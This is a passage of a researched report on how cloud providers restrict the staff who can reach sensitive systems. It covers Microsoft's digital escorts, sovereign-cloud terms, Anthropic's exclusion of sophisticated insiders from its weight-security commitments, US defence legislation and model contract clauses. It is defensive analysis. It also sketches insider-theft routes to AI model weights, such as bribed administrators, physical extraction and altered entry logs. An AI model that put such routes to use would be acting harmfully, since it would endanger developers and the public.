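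AWS says that only US citizens working in the United States operate AWS GovCloud. Google instead offers Assured Workloads, which applies restrictions to a customer's projects inside its ordinary cloud. The customer chooses a package of controls, and some packages limit support to US persons in the United States.

Even in these clouds, some help can come from abroad. In a reply on its community site, Microsoft said that screened US persons manage Azure Government and its most restricted office services, but that foreign nationals may help with support cases that need no access to the system, such as a printing problem in Microsoft Word. This is sensible, because someone can explain a printer setting without seeing a document, but Microsoft used the same reasoning to defend digital escorting.

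### Screened staff and escorts

A promise that only screened staff have access does not necessarily rule out unscreened engineers working through escorts. Microsoft announced in *Raising the Bar* (July 2016) that it was screening "all our operators" for Azure Government to a Defense Department standard. At about the same time, it was arranging to hire escorts for engineers who had not passed that screening. The announcement is consistent with this arrangement only if an engineer who dictates commands to an escort does not count as an operator.

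The same problem arose in Government Community Cloud, which several civilian departments used. In a post about the service, Microsoft told customers that some government rules required support from screened US persons as well as data storage in the United States. But ProPublica found that engineers in China had helped maintain this cloud under escort. When ProPublica asked about this in July 2025, Microsoft promised to review over the following month whether it needed further measures.

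Microsoft interpreted "only screened US persons have access" as allowing engineers in Shanghai to write the commands, though a customer reading that phrase would probably assume otherwise. The Justice Department's phrase, "access or assist in", leaves much less room for this interpretation, but Microsoft used foreign engineers for the department too.

Before its first article in July 2025, ProPublica asked the other large providers about escorts. AWS and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond. All three gave ProPublica statements later that month. Google denied having an escort programme, but AWS and Oracle ruled out only Chinese support.

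There is no evidence that AWS or Oracle used escorts, but a federal customer cannot rule it out from those answers. AWS's rule that citizens operate GovCloud does not exclude escorts, since Microsoft had a similar rule for Azure Government. None of the three statements was a contractual promise.

### Fingerprints and signatures for police data

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) division sets security rules for criminal records and similar information that American police forces share. Cloud provider workers who could read this information unencrypted generally have to pass a fingerprint check. The FBI's policy also requires each contractor's workers to personally sign a certification that they will follow its security addendum, whereas most personnel terms bind only the company.

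Microsoft checks the fingerprints against the FBI's database and runs a criminal records check and a credit check. According to Microsoft, if the state has enrolled in its programme, an adjudicator designated by the state agency responsible for the data then judges the results. A separate CJIS Management Agreement governs the services it covers.

This arrangement comes closer than the others to giving the customer a veto over individual workers. The provider proposes a worker, and an official on the customer's side decides whether that person's record is acceptable. Under most other terms, the provider decides, and the customer learns only that the workers have passed.

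The signature probably adds less than the fingerprint check. It makes it harder for a worker to plead ignorance and may discourage one who is tempted to look up a neighbour, but it won't reveal whether a worker who signed has taken a bribe. Both measures cover only people who count as having access, so a provider that didn't count escorted engineers could leave them out of the checks.

The US government can also demand personnel limits through a national-security agreement when a company needs its permission, such as for a foreign investment or an undersea cable licence. These agreements can require the company to screen workers and get the government's consent before foreign nationals access sensitive systems. The company accepts these terms to get the deal or licence, so the government has much more leverage than an ordinary customer.

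### AWS's European staff

AWS has accepted the most precise published staff restriction in Europe. In the addendum for its European Sovereign Cloud, dated 5 December 2025, AWS "represents and warrants" that only a defined group of staff operate the services, provide support, operate the computing infrastructure and control its technical systems. A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true, so a customer could claim a breach of contract if someone outside that group, such as an engineer in Seattle, did one of these jobs.

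To belong to the group, a worker must meet all of these conditions:

- An AWS company registered in the European Union employs the worker.
- The worker is an EU resident or an EU citizen.
- The worker is in the European Union while doing the job.

The first condition excludes a staffing company's workers, even a French citizen in Paris, because AWS does not employ them. Most of Microsoft's escorts worked for contractors and would have failed an equivalent test. AWS may still use subcontractors for other work and remains responsible for what they do. It is less clear whether a chip maker's technician who repairs a server would count as operating the infrastructure.

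The second condition does not require citizenship. Amazon has announced that it is adding EU citizenship to its hiring requirements for this cloud as it gradually moves to an EU-citizen staff, but the December 2025 addendum does not oblige it to do so. A customer who chooses the service because EU citizens will run it is relying on a hiring policy that AWS could change.

AWS also states in the contract that its personnel outside the European Union have no technical means of accessing customers' content. Staff in the EU must follow EU law under their terms of employment. AWS trains them to handle government demands for data and tells them about the protections for workers who report possible violations. These measures could matter if managers in the United States told a German engineer to do something EU law forbids.

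The addendum does not cover AWS Professional Services, the consultants customers hire to help set up their systems. The four restricted jobs also do not clearly include writing the software, so developers in Seattle could write code that European staff install and run. The addendum therefore only partly restricts access through software updates. AWS may also send content outside the European Union if a valid government order compels it, after trying to redirect or challenge the order.

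Customers have limited means of checking whether AWS complies with the staff warranty. They can ask for the report of AWS's annual security audit, but the addendum gives them no list of staff and no right to inspect employment records. It also sets no payment for breaking the warranty, so a customer would have to rely on the main agreement and prove any loss.

### Microsoft's European supervisors

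In June 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced Data Guardian. Engineers outside Europe may still work on systems that hold European customers' data, but Microsoft staff who live in Europe approve each remote connection and monitor it in real time. Microsoft records the access in a tamper-evident ledger, which is designed to show whether anyone has altered it.

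Data Guardian looks much like digital escorting, in that a local person supervises an engineer who may be on another continent. The important difference is the log, which should show who connected and when. Microsoft also planned a tool to let customers set Data Guardian policies and read log entries. The Defense Department does not seem to have had such a tool with escorts.

Microsoft's announcement requires the supervisors to live in Europe, but it sets no standard for their skills, such as understanding the system or the engineer's commands. Living in Europe does not make a supervisor who cannot read a script any more useful. "Europe" is also broader than AWS's "EU" and could include people in Britain or Switzerland.

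Data Guardian also seems to be less binding than AWS's warranty. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a review of Microsoft's European promises by two of its executives, says that Data Guardian "ensures" European approval and monitoring of all such access, but does not say that Microsoft has put this in contracts. It does say that Microsoft has made another promise, to fight in court any government order to suspend cloud services in Europe, legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

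Customers who do not want Microsoft's staff to run the service have another option in France and Germany. In France, Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, operates Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies, critical infrastructure and essential services. In Germany, Microsoft has a similar agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, to serve the public sector. These arrangements go further than a rule about the operator's staff because they replace the operator, although Microsoft still supplies the software.

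### The terms compared

| Arrangement | Duty about staff | Who can get it | Main check | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud | US citizens in the United States operate it | US public bodies and approved American companies | Federal security assessments | Government and defence-industry customers |
| Azure Government | Only screened US persons have potential access | US public bodies and eligible partners | Federal assessments, outside audits | The same |
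| Google Assured Workloads | Under some packages, US persons in the United States provide support | Google Cloud customers that choose the package | Audits and access logs | Regulated customers, without building a separate cloud |
| FBI criminal-justice rules | Fingerprint checks and signed certifications | Agencies with criminal-justice data | State officials can judge each worker's record | Police and court customers |
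| US national-security agreement | Varies; may need government consent for foreign nationals | The US government | Government oversight | A licence or approval for a deal |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's own EU-based employees operate and support it | Any customer with an account there | Annual audit chosen by AWS | European public bodies and regulated companies |
| Microsoft Data Guardian | European residents approve and monitor remote access | Microsoft's European cloud customers | Tamper-evident log | It can keep using engineers outside Europe |
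| Bleu and Delos Cloud | Another company's staff operate the service | Mainly public bodies; in France also critical services | National security requirements | Customers who want a national operator |

### What the restrictions cost

Restricted clouds usually cost more to run because the provider needs a separate workforce and often separate equipment. AWS charges more for many machines in GovCloud than for the same machines in its ordinary US regions. The difference varies by machine and covers isolated infrastructure and government compliance as well as staff, so it does not isolate the cost of a nationality rule.

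Microsoft cited this expense to argue for Data Guardian. It said a separate sovereign cloud often meant "running duplicate systems and teams", moving the customer's work to a new environment and limiting the customer's access to technologies such as AI, while Data Guardian would need no migration. The point is fair, but Microsoft had an interest in making it because AWS was about to open a separate European cloud. Supervising foreign engineers also protects customers less than replacing them, which is partly why it is cheaper.

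Microsoft warns developers that some ordinary Azure services may be unavailable in Azure Government and that others may work differently. A company whose product depends on one of those services would have to rewrite part of it, which could easily cost more than a higher hourly rate.

### Can a private customer get these terms?

Providers first accepted strict personnel terms for governments, which had laws to enforce and large budgets. ProPublica noted that Microsoft has told investors it receives "substantial revenue from government contracts". A state police force can refuse to move its records until the provider's workers have submitted fingerprints. Every other force in the country needs much the same screening, so the provider can spread the cost over many customers.

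Private companies now benefit from some of these terms. American companies can apply to use GovCloud, and AWS sells its European Sovereign Cloud to businesses as well as public bodies. SCHUFA, a German credit information company, plans to move data on more than 69 million consumers there. It told Amazon that it wanted a service "operated exclusively by EU-resident staff". SCHUFA did not have to negotiate that restriction because AWS had already put it in the standard contract for all customers of that cloud.

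AWS's *Design approach* describes staffing as a key distinction between the European Sovereign Cloud and its other regions. A bank would have to choose the European Sovereign Cloud to get the same warranty. An account in AWS's ordinary Frankfurt region would not include it, even though the bank's data might also stay in Germany.

Regulators have sometimes won better terms for all customers, including companies that took no part in the talks. The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse negotiated with Microsoft for three years over its office software. One of the seven problems the commissioner raised was poor notice of new subprocessors, and PPC Land reports that Microsoft's answer included the six-month notice period. That gain was only partly secure, since Microsoft introduced the shorter period for AI subprocessors about six months after the commissioner accepted the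 arrangement.

There is much less public evidence that individual private customers have obtained their own staff restrictions. Large cloud contracts are usually confidential, so some may contain one. Customers can still ask for one under the published terms. For its European cloud, AWS requires both sides to agree in writing to any extra instructions about personal data, including any additional fee, and the customer may leave if AWS refuses. Microsoft requires an amendment to the agreement.

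A provider has a practical reason to refuse most requests for personnel terms. The same engineers maintain equipment shared by thousands of customers, so it would be hard to keep one of them away from a single customer's data without isolating that customer's machines. A small AI company that rents a few servers would be asking the provider to reorganise its support teams. A large developer that rents a whole building has a much better chance of getting such terms, because the provider can assign a fixed group of people to that site and charge the developer for them.

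## What protects AI model weights from the provider's own staff today?

Developers that rent their computers rely mainly on the cloud provider to restrain its own staff. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on other companies' clouds, excludes two groups from the thieves it tries to stop: insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, and states that target the company specifically. Its policy does not specify whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. A law passed in December 2025 will lead to security rules for AI models and the companies that host them, but only for systems the Defense Department acquires.

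### Who holds the weights

Google runs its Gemini models on its own machines, though it keeps some servers in other companies' buildings. Most of the people who could reach the weights work for Google, so it can decide whom to hire, watch and dismiss, and it doesn't have to ask another company who its administrators are. This does not make the weights safe. Linwei Ding copied Google's confidential AI files for 11 months while he worked there.

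This question applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because other companies run hardware they use. Oracle runs the hardware at Abilene on which OpenAI trains its models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed its main models as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. All three cloud providers also develop AI models, so Anthropic depends on its competitors' staff.

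Anthropic also offers Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance, and the Defense Department's rules for Secret data also require clearances for provider staff. But Anthropic makes Claude Gov by further training its commercial models, and a thief who wanted the underlying model could try to copy it from an ordinary data centre. The stricter vetting in the secret clouds therefore protects only what the further training added.

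### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for discussing weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Its five security levels (SL) describe increasingly capable attackers:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take easy opportunities.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies.
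- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Insiders become a main concern at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, a developer should also assume that a state will try to recruit somebody at the data centre, since this may be easier than breaking in over the network. The SL5 Task Force, a later group, is working out what SL5 would require in practice.

AI developers have been more willing to adopt the scale than to promise to reach its upper levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

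For models that automate research, Anthropic also recommends controls that can restrain malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including contractors and the chief executive. A cloud administrator would fit that description. But Anthropic adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from either company.

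Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a broad improvement in security is not until 1 July 2027. By then, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the items on its list.

### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic calls its current protections for powerful models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In the February risk report, Anthropic said these should protect weights against most attackers outside governments, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and against "unsophisticated insiders". They are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders" or states that target the company specifically.

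Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. It means an insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. If provider staff count as insiders, the definition includes an ordinary support engineer who can get administrator rights for an hour on a server running Claude. The exclusion therefore covers the people with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

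Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it through "insider compromise", so an engineer whom Chinese intelligence had pressured into helping would be out of scope for that reason too. Insider compromise is the main danger that people saw in Microsoft's use of engineers in China.

In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion, which had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its changelog, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards and using it to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to defeat the safeguards with a prompt than to steal the weights. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk.

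This argument is sensible when applied to lone terrorists, but much weaker for a state that wants the model for itself, because a state needs only one thief. The argument is also based on a count of employees, and Anthropic did not say how many people at its cloud providers might be capable of theft.

Anthropic kept the exclusion in its next risk report, according to the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. It also expected the problem to get harder, partly because it was adding computing capacity from providers with uneven security, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes other ways of getting a model without safeguards.

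The February report lists ten security controls. Most of them restrict people who come in through Anthropic's own accounts and devices. They would do less against someone who controls the machine underneath:

| Control | Against an Anthropic employee or a stolen account | Against a provider's administrator or technician |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves access to weights | Stops one person acting alone | No effect on someone who can read the server's memory directly |
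| Approved devices, hardware login keys, hourly logins | Makes a stolen password much less useful | Little effect, because provider staff have their own logins |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Slows the copying of several terabytes | Useful if that person cannot change the limit or carry the copy out |
| Limits on where weights can be stored | Blocks copying to an outside account | Depends on the provider enforcing the rule against its own staff |
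| Central monitoring | Can flag unusual requests | Can flag only what the provider's systems report |

A provider can fill many of these gaps with its own controls, as AWS says it has done by removing administrator logins. Outsiders cannot judge how well the two sets of controls fit together. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. Secrecy about weaknesses is reasonable because thieves could use the details, but it leaves the public with little more than a list of controls.

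In October 2024, Anthropic described a non-binding plan to plant fake model weights as bait and watch for anyone who opened them. This could work against both employees and a provider's administrators, since an administrator has no more reason to open such a file than an employee does. It would not catch someone who copied the real weights from a computer's memory.

Other companies' workers have already misused access to Anthropic's models. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody reached the weights. Cloud provider staff pose a similar problem for Anthropic, since another company chooses and vets them too.

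### The argument on LessWrong

Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies while putting its weights in the data centres of three large competitors. In November 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that it could not do both. Habryka runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. The argument goes roughly like this:

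1. Anthropic's policy said it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and named corporate espionage teams among those attackers.
2. Customers could use Claude in many ordinary Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just agreed to host it too. Copies of the weights were therefore probably in many of these companies' data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could let its own spies reach the servers. They could alter the entry logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine they controlled.
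4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights from a running server.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

The policy in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company called a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

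Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because "insiders" could include people at partner companies. He cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support this reading. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft.

Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He explained that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorisation, and said he was unsure why the policy referred to access to "systems".

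This clarification changed Karnofsky's answer considerably, because it brought back into scope technicians who can touch the server but have no permission to see the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details and that the judgement was not his to make.

Anthropic's staff had thus offered two defences that are hard to reconcile. They said that the company had never promised to stop these people, and also that it had promised to and was keeping its word.

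Habryka's reading of what Anthropic promised is the stronger one. The policy required the company to document how it would protect its models even in "a third-party partner's environment", which would be odd if the partner's staff were not covered. Anthropic's explanation of the May change also used the word "employees". Usage in the RAND report is less decisive. One commenter found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" there, which could include other people, but almost every other passage on insiders mentioned only employees.

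Habryka's claim that a team could extract the weights "without too much difficulty" is less well supported. Another commenter replied that AWS's Nitro servers give staff no way to read customer data, and that NCC Group had reviewed the design. That is a good answer for an administrator working remotely but a poor one for a team inside the building, because NCC Group did not assess physical security. The cheap attacks on Intel and AMD processors support Habryka's general point that physical access is dangerous, but researchers did not carry them out on the servers that run Claude.

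An unusual number of people would also have to keep quiet, including the executive, the thieves, whoever maintains the logs and the researchers who later use the stolen model. Habryka acknowledged that the plot was unlikely, and gave about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

The argument is stronger if it leaves out the executive. A criminal gang could bribe a provider's administrator, as criminals bribed Coinbase's support agents. Anthropic says it protects weights against organised crime but not against insiders with this kind of access, so it is unclear whether it claims to protect them against a gang that bribes such an insider. Protecting weights well against criminals is hard if the protections don't cover the insiders criminals would naturally target. A commenter in the same discussion made a similar point about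 hackers, who often break in by taking over an insider's account.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. But in the February 2026 report, Anthropic again included corporate spies and excluded sophisticated insiders. It still defined these insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", without specifying whose staff it meant.

The accusation that Anthropic broke its promise is less convincing under the current policy, because Anthropic has weakened the promise. It now says it expects to keep meeting its criteria for preventing theft of the weights, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

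Anthropic has some internal checks on its hosts. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the official responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Outside reviewers may also see nearly unredacted risk reports. Anthropic requires such a review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers. Anthropic may redact information that its contracts with other companies require it to keep secret, so the public may never learn what a host has agreed to.

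### Confidential inference

Confidential inference uses confidential computing to keep a trained model's weights from the host's administrators while the model runs to answer requests (inference). Anthropic has published a paper on how to do this. Habryka took the paper as a sign that the company's hosts did not yet meet the paper's recommendations, since most of those were not standard practice in data centres. That is a reasonable conclusion, although a company may also publish a design that it already uses in some places.

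The closest public example of such a system in use is Mantle, the attested system behind AWS's Bedrock service. Anthropic sells Claude through Bedrock, so Mantle may protect some copies of Claude's weights, but it would not protect the copies in Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Anthropic does not appear to use confidential computing throughout its work. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether "full adoption of confidential compute" was feasible for all of model development. A company that had already adopted it fully would not need the study. In April, Anthropic listed two other projects instead.

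One of them tests how the company would work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic said it had mostly measured how much the restrictions slowed people down and had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. Isolation could make it much harder to send weights out over a network, but a technician beside the server would still be a risk.

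The other project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. A prototype is running on Anthropic's production systems. The check could reveal that an intruder, including one who worked for a provider, had altered or replaced the model, but it would not reveal a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged and its answers still pass.

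Anthropic may gain more from changing who runs its machines. In October 2026, it added goals for data centre security because it was building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" servers. On a bare-metal server, the customer rents the whole machine and runs its own software directly on it, without the provider's hypervisor. This removes the access that the provider's hypervisor administrators would have had, but its technicians can still get in, and the people who write the server's firmware may be able to as well.

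If Anthropic had its own data centre, it could choose the administrators and technicians itself, as Google can. It would also have to do the vetting and guarding that it now leaves to much larger companies. It would still need outside contractors for some jobs, and any copies of Claude that stayed in the three big clouds would be no safer than before.

### Section 1513

Congress has started to regulate this area through the defense act it passed in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for AI systems, then change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

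Several parts of the section are directly relevant to provider staff. It covers model weights by name, along with source code and training data. The rules will apply to companies that store or host AI systems for the department as well as those that develop them. The framework must address theft, tampering and supply chain risks. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command and classified work.

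The section also mentions insider threats, but only those "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which does not include a cloud provider's technicians. Congress did not expressly tell the department to write rules for these technicians, but the department can still do so, because the framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security and the list is not exhaustive.

The definition of a hosting company leaves another gap. Suppose the Army buys an AI system from a developer that rents its servers from a cloud provider, which leases the building. The rules apply to the developer because it has a contract with the department. They apply to the provider only if it also has an agreement with the department to host the system. If the provider's only contract is with the developer, the department would need to make the developer pass the duties on, and another section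 of the same act limits such flow-down clauses for commercial products and services. To reach the landlord, the duties would have to pass through yet another contract.

The section does not cover a model that the department never acquires, however valuable its weights may be to a foreign government. If the department does acquire a model, it is less clear whether the section covers the copies that serve ordinary customers. The definition covers a system the department has acquired and "all associated components", including weights. The department could argue that this includes every copy of the same weights, but a developer could reply that the department acquired only the service it paid for.

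The department must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Providers will probably cite that harm to argue against expensive measures such as separate staff.

Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework or the rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares them with CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031. They could come sooner, because the department must build on CMMC and other existing frameworks.

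### Section 6601 and progress in 2026

Section 6601 of the same act instead directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA is to identify weaknesses in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain, which could include the companies that host models.

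This guidance could be useful to developers that do not sell to the Defense Department. It deals with the attackers that Anthropic says it cannot yet stop, and the NSA knows a lot about how states recruit insiders. But the guidance is not binding, so a developer would still have to persuade its cloud provider to follow it.

Neither section had visibly changed how providers treat their staff by December 2026. When the Congressional Research Service described the two sections in April, it reported no finished framework or guidance, and neither has appeared publicly since. The defense secretary had to update the congressional defense committees on section 1513 by 16 June, but the section does not require the department to publish that update.

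## What should a contract say about provider staff, and how can the customer check it?

An AI developer that wants to restrict its cloud provider's staff has to put the restrictions in its contract, because the new American rules apply mainly to Defense Department systems. The contract should require the provider to disclose who can access the model weights, limit when and from where they can access them, and give the developer records it can check against each other.

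In an invented case, an AI developer in California leases a training site in Ohio for five years. The cloud provider owns and runs the AI chips, rents the building from a property company and hires a maintenance firm, which sometimes brings in workers from a staffing agency. The provider's engineers work from Ohio, Ireland and India to provide support at all hours. A total of 300 people could access the developer's model weights. The clauses and figures for this lease are illustrations, and the predictions about how a provider would respond are inferences.

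### The federal baseline

The developer can start from SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which providers already have to follow for federal customers. Control PS-7 covers outside workers. According to FedRAMP's *External Personnel Security*, an organisation must write down its security requirements for these workers, make their employers comply and monitor whether they do. The employers must also report when a worker with system privileges leaves or changes jobs. Under the federal deadlines listed by myctrl.tools, a reference site for the controls, they must report departures immediately and transfers within 24 hours. PS-7 is useful for two relationships in this lease, because the provider's staff are outsiders to the developer and the maintenance firm's staff are outsiders to the provider.

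FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* requires an organisation to approve and monitor all repairs, keep records of them and check afterwards that its security measures still work. The organisation must also keep a list of authorised maintenance workers or firms and appoint competent people to supervise anyone who lacks authorisation.

Two optional additions would help the developer more. MA-4(5) requires a designated person to approve each remote session, and MA-4(1) requires someone to review the session logs for odd behaviour. Neither is in FedRAMP's baselines, the sets of controls that providers must meet, so the developer should ask for both by number.

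A general promise to follow SP 800-53 would also permit escorting. MA-5(1) allows maintenance workers who lack clearances or "are not U.S. citizens" to work under a cleared and technically qualified escort. Before they start, the organisation must wipe the system's memory and disconnect its storage, or use substitute controls. Nobody can wipe a server's memory while it is training a model, so the developer would rely on whatever substitutes the provider chose. FedRAMP's Class C baseline leaves out the wiping requirement.

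### The clauses

The contract needs to define access first, because otherwise a provider can avoid every other clause by deciding that somebody doesn't have access. DISA covers people who have access or "the ability to gain access", and anyone whose duties can affect a system's security. Stefanik's draft ban included access by proxy. The contract could combine these ideas by defining access as "the ability to read, copy or change the weights, or to change any system that protects them, whether directly or by instructing another person".

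With that definition in place, the main clauses might look like this:

| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Register of roles | "Only authorised personnel have access." | "The provider gives the customer a register of every role with access, including the number of people, their employers and their countries of work, and updates it within five days of a change." |
| No permanent access | "The provider minimises standing access." | "Nobody has permanent access. Each grant covers one task and ends within four hours." |
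| Customer approval | "The provider approves access through its internal process." | "No session starts until a person whom the customer has named approves it. Silence means refusal." |
| Screening | "Personnel undergo appropriate background checks." | "Each person passes the checks in Schedule 1 before gaining access and every two years afterwards. The provider sends the customer proof." |
| Location | "The provider stores customer data in the United States." | "Everyone with access is in a country listed in Schedule 2 throughout each session." |
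| Escorting | "Screened personnel supervise access." | "Nobody who fails these requirements may direct, watch or assist in a session, even under supervision, unless the customer agrees beforehand. The request identifies everyone involved, with their employers and locations." |
| Flow-down | "The provider is responsible for its subcontractors." | "The provider puts these duties in every subcontract, at every level, whose workers have access. It refuses entry to workers whose employer has not accepted them." |
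| Logs | "The provider maintains audit logs." | "Within five minutes, the provider sends the customer a record of each action, including who took part, where they were, and the full text of commands and scripts." |
| Incident notice | "The provider reports confirmed breaches without undue delay." | "The provider reports any suspected misuse of access within 24 hours and preserves the evidence." |
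| Audit | "The customer may read the provider's annual audit report." | "The customer, or an assessor it chooses, may inspect the site, select sessions to examine and interview any worker with access." |
| Remedies | "The customer may terminate for material breach." | "The provider pays a fixed sum for each unapproved session, removes a worker within an hour on any lawful request, and corrects serious audit findings within 30 days. If it fails to do so, the customer may leave without penalty." |

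Small differences in contract wording matter. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Recommended cyber security contract clauses for cloud services* (2024) advises customers to use "must" or "shall" for mandatory duties, and treats "capable of achieving" as a sign that a feature may not exist yet. The Centre's sample clause on access is a little weak. It requires the provider to take "appropriate measures" against permanent access and to grant access based on "appropriate approval", but doesn't specify who approves. The Centre offers these clauses as examples and does not endorse any of them.

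The register is hard to compile because job titles do not show who can reach a system. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's advice on the latest defence rules, recommends tracing access through shared tools, support queues, on-call rotas and emergency procedures. In the Ohio case, an engineer in Ireland might have no account at the site but belong to an emergency group that can create one, and the register should include that engineer.

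The contract should list the specific screening checks, because a private developer cannot simply order a government investigation. It should also say who pays for them, as DISA tells military customers to do. The developer's lawyers would have to make sure that the checks, and any rule based on nationality, comply with employment law.

A developer whose provider also makes AI models could also add a clause about competitors. SIFMA's *Navigating Regulatory Challenges in Cloud Services Agreements* (2024), a paper on how financial firms negotiate with cloud companies, gives the example of a term that bars the customer's competitors from acting as subcontractors. The developer in Ohio can't exclude its own provider, but it could insist that nobody who works on the provider's AI models has access to the site's systems.

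### Words that would have exposed the escorts

The weak wording on escorting, "Screened personnel supervise access", would have let Microsoft keep its arrangement unchanged. The escorts were screened, and a lawyer could reasonably call their work supervision. The wording sets no requirements for the person being supervised, who could be an engineer in Shanghai. It closely resembles the sentence in the security plan that DISA accepted.

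Three additions would each have revealed something different:

1. "Screened personnel *employed by the provider*" would have revealed that most escorts worked for staffing companies.
2. "*who can explain each command before entering it*" would have forced Microsoft to defend the escorts' technical skills.
3. "*and the provider states the employer and country of work of everyone they supervise*" would have revealed the engineers in China.

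The third addition is the most important because, if Microsoft had agreed to it, the company would have had to write "China", break the contract or lie.

John Sherman thought officials had failed to ask the "perfect question", which he told ProPublica would have needed "every conceivable prohibited condition spelled out". A customer that demands facts, such as where everyone works, does not need to have thought of China in advance. It can object to any answer it dislikes.

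FedRAMP now requires providers to document any nationality requirement for each type of account, or to state that there is none. This is an improvement, but Microsoft's engineers in China had no accounts on the defence systems, so the company could have answered truthfully without mentioning them. FedRAMP's similar guidance for maintenance workers would fit those engineers better, but it uses "should" instead of "must". In both places, FedRAMP asks for the provider's rules, not the locations of the people who do the work.

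The Defense Department may since have ended digital escorting, which the September 2025 rules allowed. DISA issued another edition of its guide on 30 June 2026, and InfusionPoints, a consultancy, interprets it as allowing escorts only for physical access, by people such as cleaners and delivery workers. Anyone who runs commands or provides technical support would then have to meet the personnel requirements themselves. But this is only the consultancy's interpretation, and a similar passage in the January 2025 edition did not stop Microsoft from using digital escorts. A developer should therefore write its own prohibition into the contract and not count on a provider to infer one.

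### Why headcount matters

Each extra person with access gives a spy another possible recruit. Suppose that each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of being recruited in a given year, and that one person's recruitment does not affect anyone else's. The chance that a spy recruits nobody in a group of *n* people is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one recruit is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

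For the 300 people in Ohio, this is 1 − 0.741, or about 26 per cent. For a group of 20 it is about 2 per cent. The gap is just as important over the whole lease:

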